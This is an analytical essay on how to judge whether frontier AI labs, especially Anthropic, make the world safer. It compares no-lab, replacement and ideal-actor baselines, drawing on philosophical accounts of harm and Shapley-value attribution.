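# Counterfactual baselines for judging safety-motivated AI labs

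## The three labs and the three baselines

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each has justified its work, at its founding or since, by arguing that advanced AI is dangerous and that the world is safer with that lab building it than without. People who disagree about this claim are often comparing the same lab with different baselines. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and its risks, made two comparisons at once in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), calling Anthropic a frustrating company and adding that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

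The first half of that verdict compares Anthropic with the other companies that are, or might be, at the frontier. The second half compares it with what the danger requires, whatever other companies do. Both can be true, but neither addresses whether the world would be better off if Anthropic had never existed. That question matters a good deal to Anthropic's critics, since even the most careful company in a race may still have made the race faster. Mowshowitz drew a similar distinction in an earlier post, *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, about the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. He wrote that what matters most is whether the constitution will work, and that a defender may only sometimes reply "compared to what alternative?"

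### Why each lab said it should exist

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng* lists the purchase as Google's largest European acquisition. The lab's stated mission contains no safety argument. In DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis described the mission as answering the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence, and he wanted the work done thoughtfully and responsibly. The founders expressed their worry about danger more plainly when they talked to recruits. According to a profile in TIME, Legg would tell job applicants how soon artificial general intelligence (an AI able to do practically any cognitive task a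 human can) might arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, now chief operating officer, began to worry about her children's future after such conversations, and joined. The implied case is that people who grasp the danger should be among those who build the technology, though it is less developed in writing than the other two labs' cases.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever was research director and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous good, or enormous damage if people built or used it incorrectly. It argued that when such AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest",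 and that a non-profit could focus better on human impact because its researchers would not have to earn a financial return. In private emails, the founders said more bluntly that they wanted someone other than Google to reach human-level AI first. Conn (2015) posted a copy of the announcement the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but on OpenAI's own page the phrase now ends at "as possible".

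Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership took safety too lightly and did not trust it with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. Anthropic has since given two reasons for building the technology it fears. The first is that safety research needs an institution able to train large models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that the most serious problems may appear only in near-human-level systems and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also conceded that research done for safety's sake might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

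The other reason concerns who else would build powerful AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. On this view, commercial success serves the mission because it funds frontier research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. Dario Amodei calls the hoped-for influence the "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that a firm can build the technology responsibly. In an October 2026 post, he argued that this strategy is far more effective when the company pursuing it is at the frontier (reported in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*, and reprinted by Mowshowitz).

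Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation, quoted in Willison (2026), commits the company to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock-market listing, gives the aim as humanity's long-term benefit instead. Neither statement of purpose mentions other developers, so Anthropic's charter promises responsibility without qualification. But the company defends its existence by comparing itself with worse developers, and a critic may fairly judge it by either standard.

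### Records and baselines

A lab's record consists of its models, releases, research, policies and lobbying, along with their effects. A baseline is the alternative someone compares that record to. Arguments about safety-motivated labs mostly rely on three baselines.

The no-lab baseline is the world as it would have been if the lab had never existed, or had closed on a stated date. The date matters. If Anthropic had not been founded in 2021, its founding team, which had led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, would have worked elsewhere, perhaps back at OpenAI. If Anthropic closed in December 2026, more than 5,000 employees would be looking for work, and everything the company had published would remain available. In either case, the baseline includes how rivals, investors and customers would have responded, and they might have filled all, part or very little of the gap.

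The replacement baseline removes that uncertainty by assuming that a profit-driven firm holds the lab's place, with its talent, capital and customers. On the website for its share offering, Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In Anthropic's replacement baseline, all of this belongs to a firm that pays for only as much safety as its customers, regulators and courts make profitable.

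The ideal-actor baseline is the conduct of a lab that always does what safety requires. Mowshowitz's phrase "insufficient to meet the moment" relies on this comparison. The day after he wrote it, he read the S-1 and concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators embedded in the company but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. If safety requires slowing down, an ideal lab slows down, and Anthropic falls short by that measure even if no competitor would do better. Unlike the other two baselines, which are whole worlds, this one describes only how a lab behaves. To construct a world from it, one has to imagine an ideal lab in the real lab's place and work out what everyone else would do.

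A lab's conduct and its effects should be judged separately. Conduct is what the lab chose, given its options and what it knew. Effects are what followed, including through other people's reactions. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, decided to use it for safety research before any public release. It began deploying Claude only once publicly available models had come closer to matching it. The company showed restraint and gave up a head start. The effect was probably smaller than the sacrifice, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the public contest over chatbots began anyway. A lab can also be lucky, as when a reckless release happens to hurt nobody. Judging conduct requires knowing what else the lab could have done and what it had reason to expect, while judging effects requires estimating what would have happened otherwise,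 which nobody can observe.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone could put a number on expected harm, meaning the harm in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability and added up. The figures here are made up and so is the unit. They also leave out AI's benefits, which a full account would have to include. With the lab, expected harm is 20. With no lab it is 18, with a profit-driven firm in the lab's place 24, and with an ideal lab there 12. The lab's effect is then

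effect = expected harm under the baseline − expected harm with the lab

so that a positive number means harm avoided and a negative number means harm added.

| Baseline | Expected harm under it | The lab's effect | Decision it naturally serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lab | 18 | 18 − 20 = −2 | Founding or closing the lab |
| Profit-driven replacement | 24 | 24 − 20 = +4 | Joining or funding the lab |
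| Ideal lab | 12 | 12 − 20 = −8 | Demanding better conduct from the lab |

The lab is the same in every row, with an expected harm of 20, but the verdict on it switches between positive and negative depending on the baseline.

The figures are consistent if the lab speeds up a race. Without it, rivals would fill only part of its place, the field would move more slowly, and harm would be 18. A profit-driven firm with the same people and money would move just as fast but take less care, so harm would be 24. The ideal lab would reduce harm only to 12, because the other labs would carry on. On these numbers, both halves of Mowshowitz's verdict are right (+4 against the profit-driven firm and −8 against the ideal lab), and so is a critic who says that the lab should never have opened (−2 against no lab).

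Harsher judgments of a lab can also be consistent with a favourable row of the table. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A lab may be the most likely to cause a catastrophe because it is in the lead, and a different firm in the lead might be more dangerous still.

How far apart the four numbers are depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic distinguished three cases in 2023. If existing techniques are already nearly enough, catastrophe is unlikely whoever builds the systems, and all four numbers are small and close together. If safety is achievable but takes a large scientific effort, a careful lab can contribute the most, and the gap between 20 and 24 should be widest. If the problem is essentially unsolvable, a careful lab that keeps building does nearly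 as much harm as a careless one, and the ideal lab stops and raises the alarm. Mowshowitz similarly thinks Anthropic looks great to anyone who believes the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are much harder than that. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about what Anthropic has done, use the same baseline, and still disagree about the size of its effect.

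### Which decision each baseline serves

The no-lab baseline fits the decision to found or close a lab, because that decision determines whether the lab exists. A founder who foresaw the invented numbers would not start the lab, because starting it adds 2. A board considering closure years later needs a no-lab baseline that begins at the closure, and its figure may no longer be 18.

An engineer with a job offer and an investor are in a different position. Neither can do much about whether the place at the frontier exists. Talent and money will go to some firm, and their choice affects what kind of firm it is, so +4 is the natural figure. But that figure measures the effect of the whole lab, and one engineer among 5,000 accounts for only a small part of it. For anyone who believes that withheld talent would shrink the field instead of passing to a profit-driven firm, the no-lab baseline applies.

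Employees, customers and legislators who press an existing lab to behave better can take its existence as given, so the ideal-actor baseline is the useful one for them. The −8 measures the room for improvement, though competition and investors may keep a real lab from achieving all of it.

A number calculated for one decision can mislead when applied to another. The −8 is a poor argument for closing the lab, since closure reduces harm only to 18, a gain of 2. Nor does the +4 by itself justify founding one. In its calculated bet, Anthropic applies the replacement baseline to a founding decision on the grounds that powerful AI is coming regardless. That condition is too weak, because powerful AI also comes in the world where harm is 18, only later or from fewer firms. The +4 counts in favour of founding only if a profit-driven firm would otherwise take more or less the whole of the new lab's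 place.

In an exchange in October 2026, the critic and the defender again used different baselines. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine things Anthropic had done that he thought conflicted with its safety mission, including dropping its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei disputed some of the items, conceded that Anthropic could have handled others better, and answered with nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. Costly decisions are evidence that Anthropic differs from a profit-driven firm, which would have avoided the cost, but Calvin could accept all nine and still want the commitment restored.

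## What it means for a lab to make things better or worse

The subtraction in the invented example is an arithmetical version of what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. *Harm* (Hanna 2015) states the account as follows: an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if it makes things go worse overall for that person than they would otherwise have gone. Most people who argue about whether a lab has made the world safer have something like this in mind. But the account has odd implications when several agents could each have brought about the same result, as is often the case with frontier labs.

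### The counterfactual account

Whether a lab makes things better or worse depends on what would have happened otherwise. Philosophers usually explain "otherwise" with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone, ranked by how closely they resemble the actual one. An event harms a person if she is better off in the closest world where it does not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the philosopher David Lewis's method for finding that world, which is to hold history fixed until just before the event, make a small change that prevents it, and let events follow the laws of nature from there.

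Under this recipe, the no-lab baseline is the closest world without Anthropic, where OpenAI's leaders in early 2021 are exactly as they were. We can't infer that OpenAI must already have been a more careful company if Anthropic's founders never left it over safety. Lewis called this kind of inference backtracking, because it reasons from a missing effect to a different cause, and he excluded it. One can still ask whether OpenAI's leaders would have become more careful later if the dissenters had stayed.

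Hanna also distinguishes overall harm from harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery harms the patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits her overall. Similarly, a lab may do harm by speeding up a race and still do more good than harm.

Failing to help someone is a harder case. In an example of Ben Bradley's that Hanna discusses, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Bradley finds it implausible that Batman has harmed Robin. Hanna thinks he has, a little, provided that Batman would otherwise have handed the clubs over. If Batman wouldn't have followed through anyway, Robin is no worse off for his change of mind. The same test applies to Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow or stop on its own. People are worse off for the change if the company would have kept its word, but they lost much less than the commitment's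 wording suggested if the company would have abandoned it the first time keeping it became expensive.

### Backup causes and surplus causes

Suppose two assassins, A and B, agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim. A fires and kills him, and B, who sees A pull the trigger, holds back. If A had not fired, B would have. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause produces the effect before a backup cause can. The dictator would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual account A's shot did him no overall harm, except perhaps by shortening his life by a few seconds.

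Lewis could still say that A caused the death. By the time A's bullet is in the air, B has stood down, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A. That makes A the killer, but the dictator is still no worse off than he would otherwise have been. Hanna accepts that result in a similar case, in which a heart attack kills Batman just before a flaming cannonball would have. On Hanna's view, the heart attack harms Batman in one respect but not overall, and Batman would have little reason to care which killed him. Others find the result intolerable. Immerman notes in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that some philosophers have responded by suggesting we give up the account, and maybe the notion of harm altogether.

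OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may be a case of preemption. Anthropic had trained its first Claude that spring and was holding it back. Suppose some company would have released a comparable chatbot within six months if OpenAI had held back too. OpenAI then started the public contest in the same sense that A killed the dictator, but overall it only brought the contest forward by up to six months. How much harm that did depends on what safety researchers and governments would have done with the time. The familiar excuse that someone else would have done it anyway is an appeal to preemption, and even when it is true, the lab is still answerable for making it happen sooner.

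Overdetermination differs in that both causes actually operate. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, so on the counterfactual account neither person harms him.

Suppose two AI companies release models in the same week, and either model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. An amateur consults both, builds a weapon and uses it in an attack. Each company can truthfully say that the attack would have happened without its release. The counterfactual account therefore implies that neither company did the harm, even though the harm was large.

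### Which alternative counts

Another weakness of the account is that it makes an act look better if the agent is the sort who would otherwise have done something worse. Norcross (2005), in *Harming In Context*, imagines Bobby Knight, a basketball coach famous for his temper, choking a philosopher who has annoyed him. Without his anger-management classes, Knight would have dismembered the man, so the choking counts as a benefit. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, accepts this criticism and generalizes it. The more malevolent the agent, the more easily a cruel act counts as a kindness, while a generous person's good act can count as a harm because she would usually have done something better.

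Labs could exploit a baseline set by their own normal behavior. A reckless company that normally uses no safeguards would count as making things better if it released a model with thin ones. If a careful company tested a model for two months instead of its usual three, it would count as making things worse, even though its model would still be safer than the reckless company's.

Norcross concluded that no single alternative is the right one. On his view, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than the *appropriate* alternative would have, and which alternative is appropriate depends partly on the conversation people are having about the act. In an example from Norcross's later book, retold by Eggleston, a father leaves half of his estate to his son, who would have inherited everything without a will but has been a bad son and deserves nothing. If people are discussing the son's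 plans to invest the whole estate, it is true that the will harmed him, but if they are discussing how he treated his father, it is true that the will benefited him.

Norcross's contextualism fits the arguments about Anthropic rather well. "Anthropic makes the world safer" may be true when said among engineers choosing between job offers, because the obvious alternative to Anthropic there is another AI company. The same words may be false among campaigners for an international halt, where the obvious alternative is that nobody builds the technology, even if the two groups agree on all the facts.

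Even so, a speaker may not pick whichever comparison is convenient. In another of Norcross's cases, an agent stands before a hundred buttons numbered 0 to 99. If she presses nothing, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 reduces the agony very slightly, each lower number reduces it further, and button 0 prevents it altogether. She presses 99. Norcross (2025) argues in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that in nearly every conversation people would compare this with pressing 0, which was just as easy and no riskier. He also thinks the word "harm" adds nothing at the fundamental level; anyone who knows what each button does already knows how badly she chose.

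Eggleston defends a fixed comparison, under which an act harms someone if that person would have been better off had the agent been inactive or absent altogether. He accepts that pressing 99 therefore benefits the victim, but thinks the agent deserves little credit for it and had strong reasons to press a lower number. Norcross replies by adding a bystander who would have taken the controls and pressed 0, but who left on seeing that someone was already there. Pressing 99 is then a benefit compared with the agent standing still, because the victim would have suffered the maximum, but a harm compared with her never having come, because the victim would have suffered nothing.

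Under the no-lab baseline, a lab is absent rather than inactive. If Anthropic were absent, others could use its researchers and computing power, perhaps well and perhaps badly. An inactive Anthropic would keep both but train no models. Comparing the real Anthropic with an inactive one would probably be less favourable to the company, since idle researchers cannot speed up a rival.

Hanna's solution gives special standing to the alternatives a free agent could have chosen. He would compare Knight choking the man with a world in which Knight does not freely perform an act of that type. He classifies the act by Knight's fundamental intention, which is to hurt the man, so the right comparison is with Knight leaving the man alone. This assumes that Knight could have done so. If rage had overwhelmed Knight and choking the man was the only way he could stop himself from doing worse, Hanna agrees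 that the choking was a benefit.

This seems a better way to judge conduct than letting the conversation determine the comparison. A company can defend its conduct if it had no better option, but not merely because it could have done worse. But this standard is harder to apply to a company than to a coach. One executive may intend a release to pay for safety research, another may want to beat a competitor, and outsiders can seldom tell which intention was fundamental.

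A simpler remedy for judging effects is to state the contrast explicitly. Sinnott-Armstrong favors this in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, where he finds it difficult to say what makes an alternative appropriate. "Anthropic made the world more dangerous than it would have been without Anthropic, and less dangerous than a profit-driven firm in its place would have made it" is clumsy, but whether it is true doesn't depend on who is listening.

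### Parfit's moral mathematics

Choosing a better alternative for each agent does not help with Parfit's two gunmen, X and Y, because neither could have kept the victim alive. Parfit kept the counterfactual account as a measure of what a single act does, but he denied that an act's own effects settle whether it is wrong. He argued that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. X and Y act wrongly because together they kill the victim.

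Parfit would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. To leave Astaire out, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

The limit matters in another of his cases. X has tricked Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a stranger's life, but only in a way that kills Parfit at once. Parfit thought Y should do it. X alone makes up the smallest group, because Y would not have killed Parfit if X had not poisoned him. Anthropic's calculated bet puts the company in much the same position as Y. The argument is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, joining the race adds little harm and may do some good. This defence works only if the race was already unavoidable when the company joined. If it was still avoidable in 2021, an entrant could be one of those responsible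 for the harm, as X is.

Parfit listed five mistakes in moral mathematics, including ignoring the effects of sets of acts and ignoring very small chances. He argued that an engineer may reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people, nor when the chance applies to each of many reactor components every day. In an invented AI example, if each large training run carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and the industry carried out a hundred independent runs, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%, even though every lab could truthfully describe each of its own runs as 99.9% safe.

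He also thought it a mistake to ignore effects too small for anyone to notice. He returned to a case he called the Harmless Torturers in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft (Parfit 1988). At first, each torturer inflicts severe pain on one victim by turning a switch many times. Later, each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once, so none of them makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. The victims suffer just as much as before, and Parfit held that the torturers act just as wrongly. An engineer who is one of thousands at a lab can say of almost any dangerous project that her contribution made no noticeable difference. On Parfit's reasoning this is no defence, although she may deserve less blame than someone who did it all alone.

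In the draft, Parfit also withdrew the book's claim that morality sometimes needs to appeal to what people do together. He now held that neither of the two gunmen acted wrongly in the sense that depends on actual results. But if neither knew about the other, each had every reason to believe he was killing someone, and that is enough for blame. Similarly, a lab that releases a model it has good reason to think dangerous can deserve blame even if a rival's release later turns out to have made its own irrelevant.

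Parfit then pictured outcomes as a landscape, with better ones on higher ground. People in a flat valley can climb out only if they all move, but trying alone does no damage. People on a lower peak could reach a higher one by moving together, but anyone who moves alone goes downhill. A lab that could slow down may be in either situation. It is in the valley if slowing down alone would change nothing, and it should then slow down whenever there is some chance that the others will follow. It is on a lower peak if slowing down alone would make matters worse by giving the lead to a more careless lab. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's position to be that it would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did, which makes sense for a company that believes it is on a lower peak.

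### Dividing harm among several labs

When a group causes harm together, we still need to decide how much of it to assign to each member. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve together, has a standard answer called the Shapley value. A member's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the total when they join, taken over every order in which the members could have joined.

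Suppose that one frontier lab alone would cause 2 units of harm, any two would cause 9, and all three cause 10. These figures are invented, but the jump from 2 to 9 is plausible because a lone lab has nobody to race against. The three labs can enter the field in six different orders.

| Order of arrival | Lab A adds | Lab B adds | Lab C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 1 | 7 |
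| B, A, C | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

In general, for a set N of n members, where v(S) is the harm that a group S would cause on its own, member i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every group S that leaves i out. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

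The simple counterfactual gives a much smaller figure. If any one lab were removed and the other two stayed as they are, harm would fall from 10 to 9. Each lab is then responsible for 1 unit, which leaves 7 of the 10 units unattributed.

Assigning blame by the labs' actual order of entry does produce shares that add up to 10, but the shares are very uneven. The first lab gets 2, the second 7 and the third 1. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded in that order, so on these made-up figures OpenAI would get most of the blame and Anthropic hardly any, even if all three had behaved identically.

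Order of entry is also a poor guide to what a founder could have expected. The founders of the second lab add 7 to the total if no other lab enters. If a third lab is coming regardless, they add only 1, raising the eventual total from 9 to 10. If the third lab will exist only because some of their own staff leave to start it, as happened when OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, they add 8, raising the eventual total from 2 to 10. A counterfactual estimate has to include such reactions, and deleting one lab from a list of three leaves them out.

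Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued for using Shapley values instead of simple counterfactuals when several parties contribute to a result. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and either would have sufficed, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of one half. In another example, ten people replicate OpenAI's GPT-2 language model and release it. Together they do 10 million units of damage, all of which the first release would have done alone. Each person's counterfactual damage is zero, but each one's Shapley share is 1 million. According to Sempere, the Shapley value is the only measure that meets a few simple requirements: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors receive equal shares, and nobody gains or loses by coming earlier or later.

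Sempere also argued that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do badly as a group. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If they fund the joint project, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project needs both of them. But the separate projects would have produced 20 in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to choose the separate projects.

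But suppose Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project. Alice can now add 15 by joining him or 10 by going elsewhere. If she decides by her shares of the credit, 7.5 and 10, she will go elsewhere, and the world will be 5 units worse off. Parfit had made the same objection in 1984 to the general practice of crediting people with a share of the total. In his example, four people's weight on a platform is enough to save a hundred trapped miners, and four are already going. A fifth could join them and claim a fifth of the credit, or twenty lives. She could instead go elsewhere and save ten people who will otherwise die, and she plainly should.

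The example of the three labs shows both the appeal of Shapley values and the problem with them. Suppose each lab also produces benefits of 2. With all three running, the benefits of 6 and harm of 10 give a total of −4. If one lab closes alone, it removes 1 unit of harm but gives up 2 of benefit, so the total falls to −5. If all three close, the total is 0. The −4 outcome is therefore one of Parfit's lower peaks. A board that counts only its own effect will rightly keep its lab open, and if all three boards reason this way, the total stays at −4. A board that compares its lab's Shapley share of the harm, 3.33, with its benefits of 2 will close the lab, which works very well if the other two also close but is a mistake if they don't.

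Defenders of Shapley values can reply that decisions already made should count as part of the circumstances. Once Bob has committed his money, Alice is the only one still choosing, and for a single agent the Shapley value and the counterfactual value are the same. This answers the objection, but only by basing the decision on the counterfactual. Rival labs complicate the reply further because they watch what a lab does and react, so they are neither fixed like Bob's payment nor partners in a joint plan.

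A Shapley share also depends on who counts as a contributor. Sempere found that the figures for a vaccination campaign changed when he treated the Indian government as ten agencies instead of one. If we add a single chip maker that all three labs need to train anything, its share of the harm is 5.25 and each lab's falls from 3.33 to 1.58, although no lab has changed its behaviour and the total is still 10. Shapley shares are therefore most useful when the parties have already agreed on who counts, as they might when negotiating a joint slowdown or dividing the cost of a safety fund. A board deciding on its own whether to close its lab needs to know what the other labs would do next.

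## The world without the lab: the dispute over Anthropic

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and a former employee each compared the real world with one without Anthropic, and they disagreed about which was better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company's purpose was to bring the overall risk from AI below what it would be "if we didn't exist", and that its record supports the strategy. Shaya Zarkesh had joined in October 2024 and gone on to lead a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he had quit about three months earlier, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence had left the world better off. But a world without Anthropic can mean several things, and the answer depends on which one we compare with the real world.

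### Taking Anthropic out of the world

A no-lab baseline must specify when the lab is removed, where its people and money go instead, and how to decide which later events change. Under Lewis's recipe, a later event changes only if the lab helped cause it, directly or through other people's reactions.

The rule is hard to apply. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* puts the growth in the world's AI computing capacity since the start of 2022 at a factor of 1,000. Most of that growth belongs in the baseline, since chip makers had many other customers, but the part that Anthropic's orders paid for may not. It is harder to decide whether the baseline should include the founding of Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023. Some people think investors backed xAI so eagerly because Anthropic had intensified the race, while others think ChatGPT would have been enough to make them that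 eager. The rule does at least stop a defender from deleting Anthropic's safety research from the baseline while leaving in all the competition that Anthropic provoked.

If Anthropic had never been founded in 2021, the outcome would depend mostly on where its founders went instead. If Dario Amodei, a former head of OpenAI's safety team, and the other founders had stayed, OpenAI would have kept some of its best model builders and some of its strongest internal critics. It would probably have moved faster, but how careful it would have been depends on whether the critics could have started winning arguments. If the founders had gone to universities, OpenAI would still have lost them but would not have gained a competitor. The race would probably have been slowest in this case, but the founders would have had no frontier models to do safety research on. In government, they might have written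 better rules, but they would also have had no models of their own.

Removal in December 2026 is a different matter.

| | Never founded in 2021 | Closed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | The founders stay at OpenAI or leave for academia or government | More than 5,000 employees look for work |
| Anthropic's research and example | Missing, except for what others would have produced | Already public |
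| Speed-up that Anthropic has already caused | Never happens | Cannot be undone |
| Competition that disappears | Everything since 2021 | Only what is still to come |

If Anthropic closed, its employees could go straight to OpenAI and Google, but they could also go elsewhere. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) considers turning both companies into university research centres, but prefers turning them into government agencies that provide AI as a public good. That proposal applies if both companies collapse, which would remove the two that Second Thoughts regards as setting the industry's pace, whereas closing Anthropic alone would leave OpenAI in the lead.

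The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this would be a mistake. In *Against SURA* (2026), he argues against the view that safety-minded companies must stop on their own and raise awareness, whatever their competitors do. He would prefer a global pause. If that proves impossible, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, and to use the time for alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) with the most advanced models. A company that had closed would have no lead to use in this way, though the loss may be small. In the critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month's lead.

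So someone can think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would be one too. Zarkesh comes close to this position. He finds the company's net impact hard to justify, but says it is now in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better.

### The case that Anthropic made things worse

Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to favour progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He thinks this change in strategy caused four kinds of harm: Anthropic pushed the frontier forward, helped China through distillation, pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and hampered cooperation. He does not estimate the size of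 any of these harms.

There is good evidence that Anthropic pushed the frontier. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes an early podcast in which Amodei said that labs shouldn't race ahead or build models much bigger than everyone else's. By September 2026, Karpf judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei now accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but he thinks the influence that comes with leading is worth it.

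How much Anthropic accelerated the field is another question. As with the release of ChatGPT, the direct effect is limited to the time someone else would have needed to catch up. The indirect effect has no such limit, because competitors may work faster when they have a rival to catch. In a report in Daily Sabah, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI benchmarking company Arena, called the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI "all-out war" and said that whenever one releases something, the bet will be that the other soon follows. That is some evidence of pressure, but a quick release from OpenAI could mean that it did its research faster, cut testing short, or already had a finished model waiting.

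The claim about China depends on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Chinese developers who distilled Claude gained something from Anthropic, but without Claude they could have used OpenAI's or Google's models. Anthropic's contribution is therefore only the extra benefit of using Claude over the next-best model. Zarkesh doesn't say how large he thinks that benefit is.

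Anthropic has also tried to slow China down. The company turned away firms under Chinese control, as Constantin reported, and has supported export controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has been withdrawing its own support for the controls, which suggests that they would have had less support in a world without Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was also the only frontier lab that declined to sign an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which come mostly from China. No one knows whether these efforts outweigh distillation.

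On self-improving AI, critics have plenty of evidence about Anthropic and much less about its effect on others. Nathan Calvin complains, in a list Mowshowitz reprinted, that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks and that Anthropic spends heavily on computing power to speed up AI research. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement, signed by scientists, lawyers and technology leaders, accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. To show that Anthropic also pushed OpenAI or Google in this direction, critics would want evidence that those companies changed their plans because of it, for example by reassigning researchers after a Claude release. Zarkesh has spoken to many employees of other labs and may know of such cases, but he doesn't describe any.

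OpenAI and Google also had reasons to automate AI research, and they had each other to compete with. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition for making every frontier company spend too little on safety, and says the problem is "not about one particular company". If Benton is right, removing Anthropic would weaken competitive pressure without ending it. So this premise is plausible but still mostly conjecture.

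Zarkesh worries most about cooperation, and thinks Anthropic's dogmatic and hawkish attitudes towards its competitors and China have made agreements harder to reach. The criticism has some merit. After the White House announced an accord on superintelligence, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The remark is on Calvin's list, and Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled it better. But in September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. The essay also proposed coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Since Anthropic's chief executive wrote one of the main proposals for an agreement, it is hard to argue that the company has only made one harder to reach.

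Favourable responses are easy to give. rahulxyz points out that the heads of the labs also signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023 and then sped up, and that OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models after the September essay. Zarkesh is more impressed by OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are normally closely guarded. He calls it an "olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He fears that Anthropic will find it hard to trust a competitor enough to respond in kind, or to support a rule under which it would lose its position.

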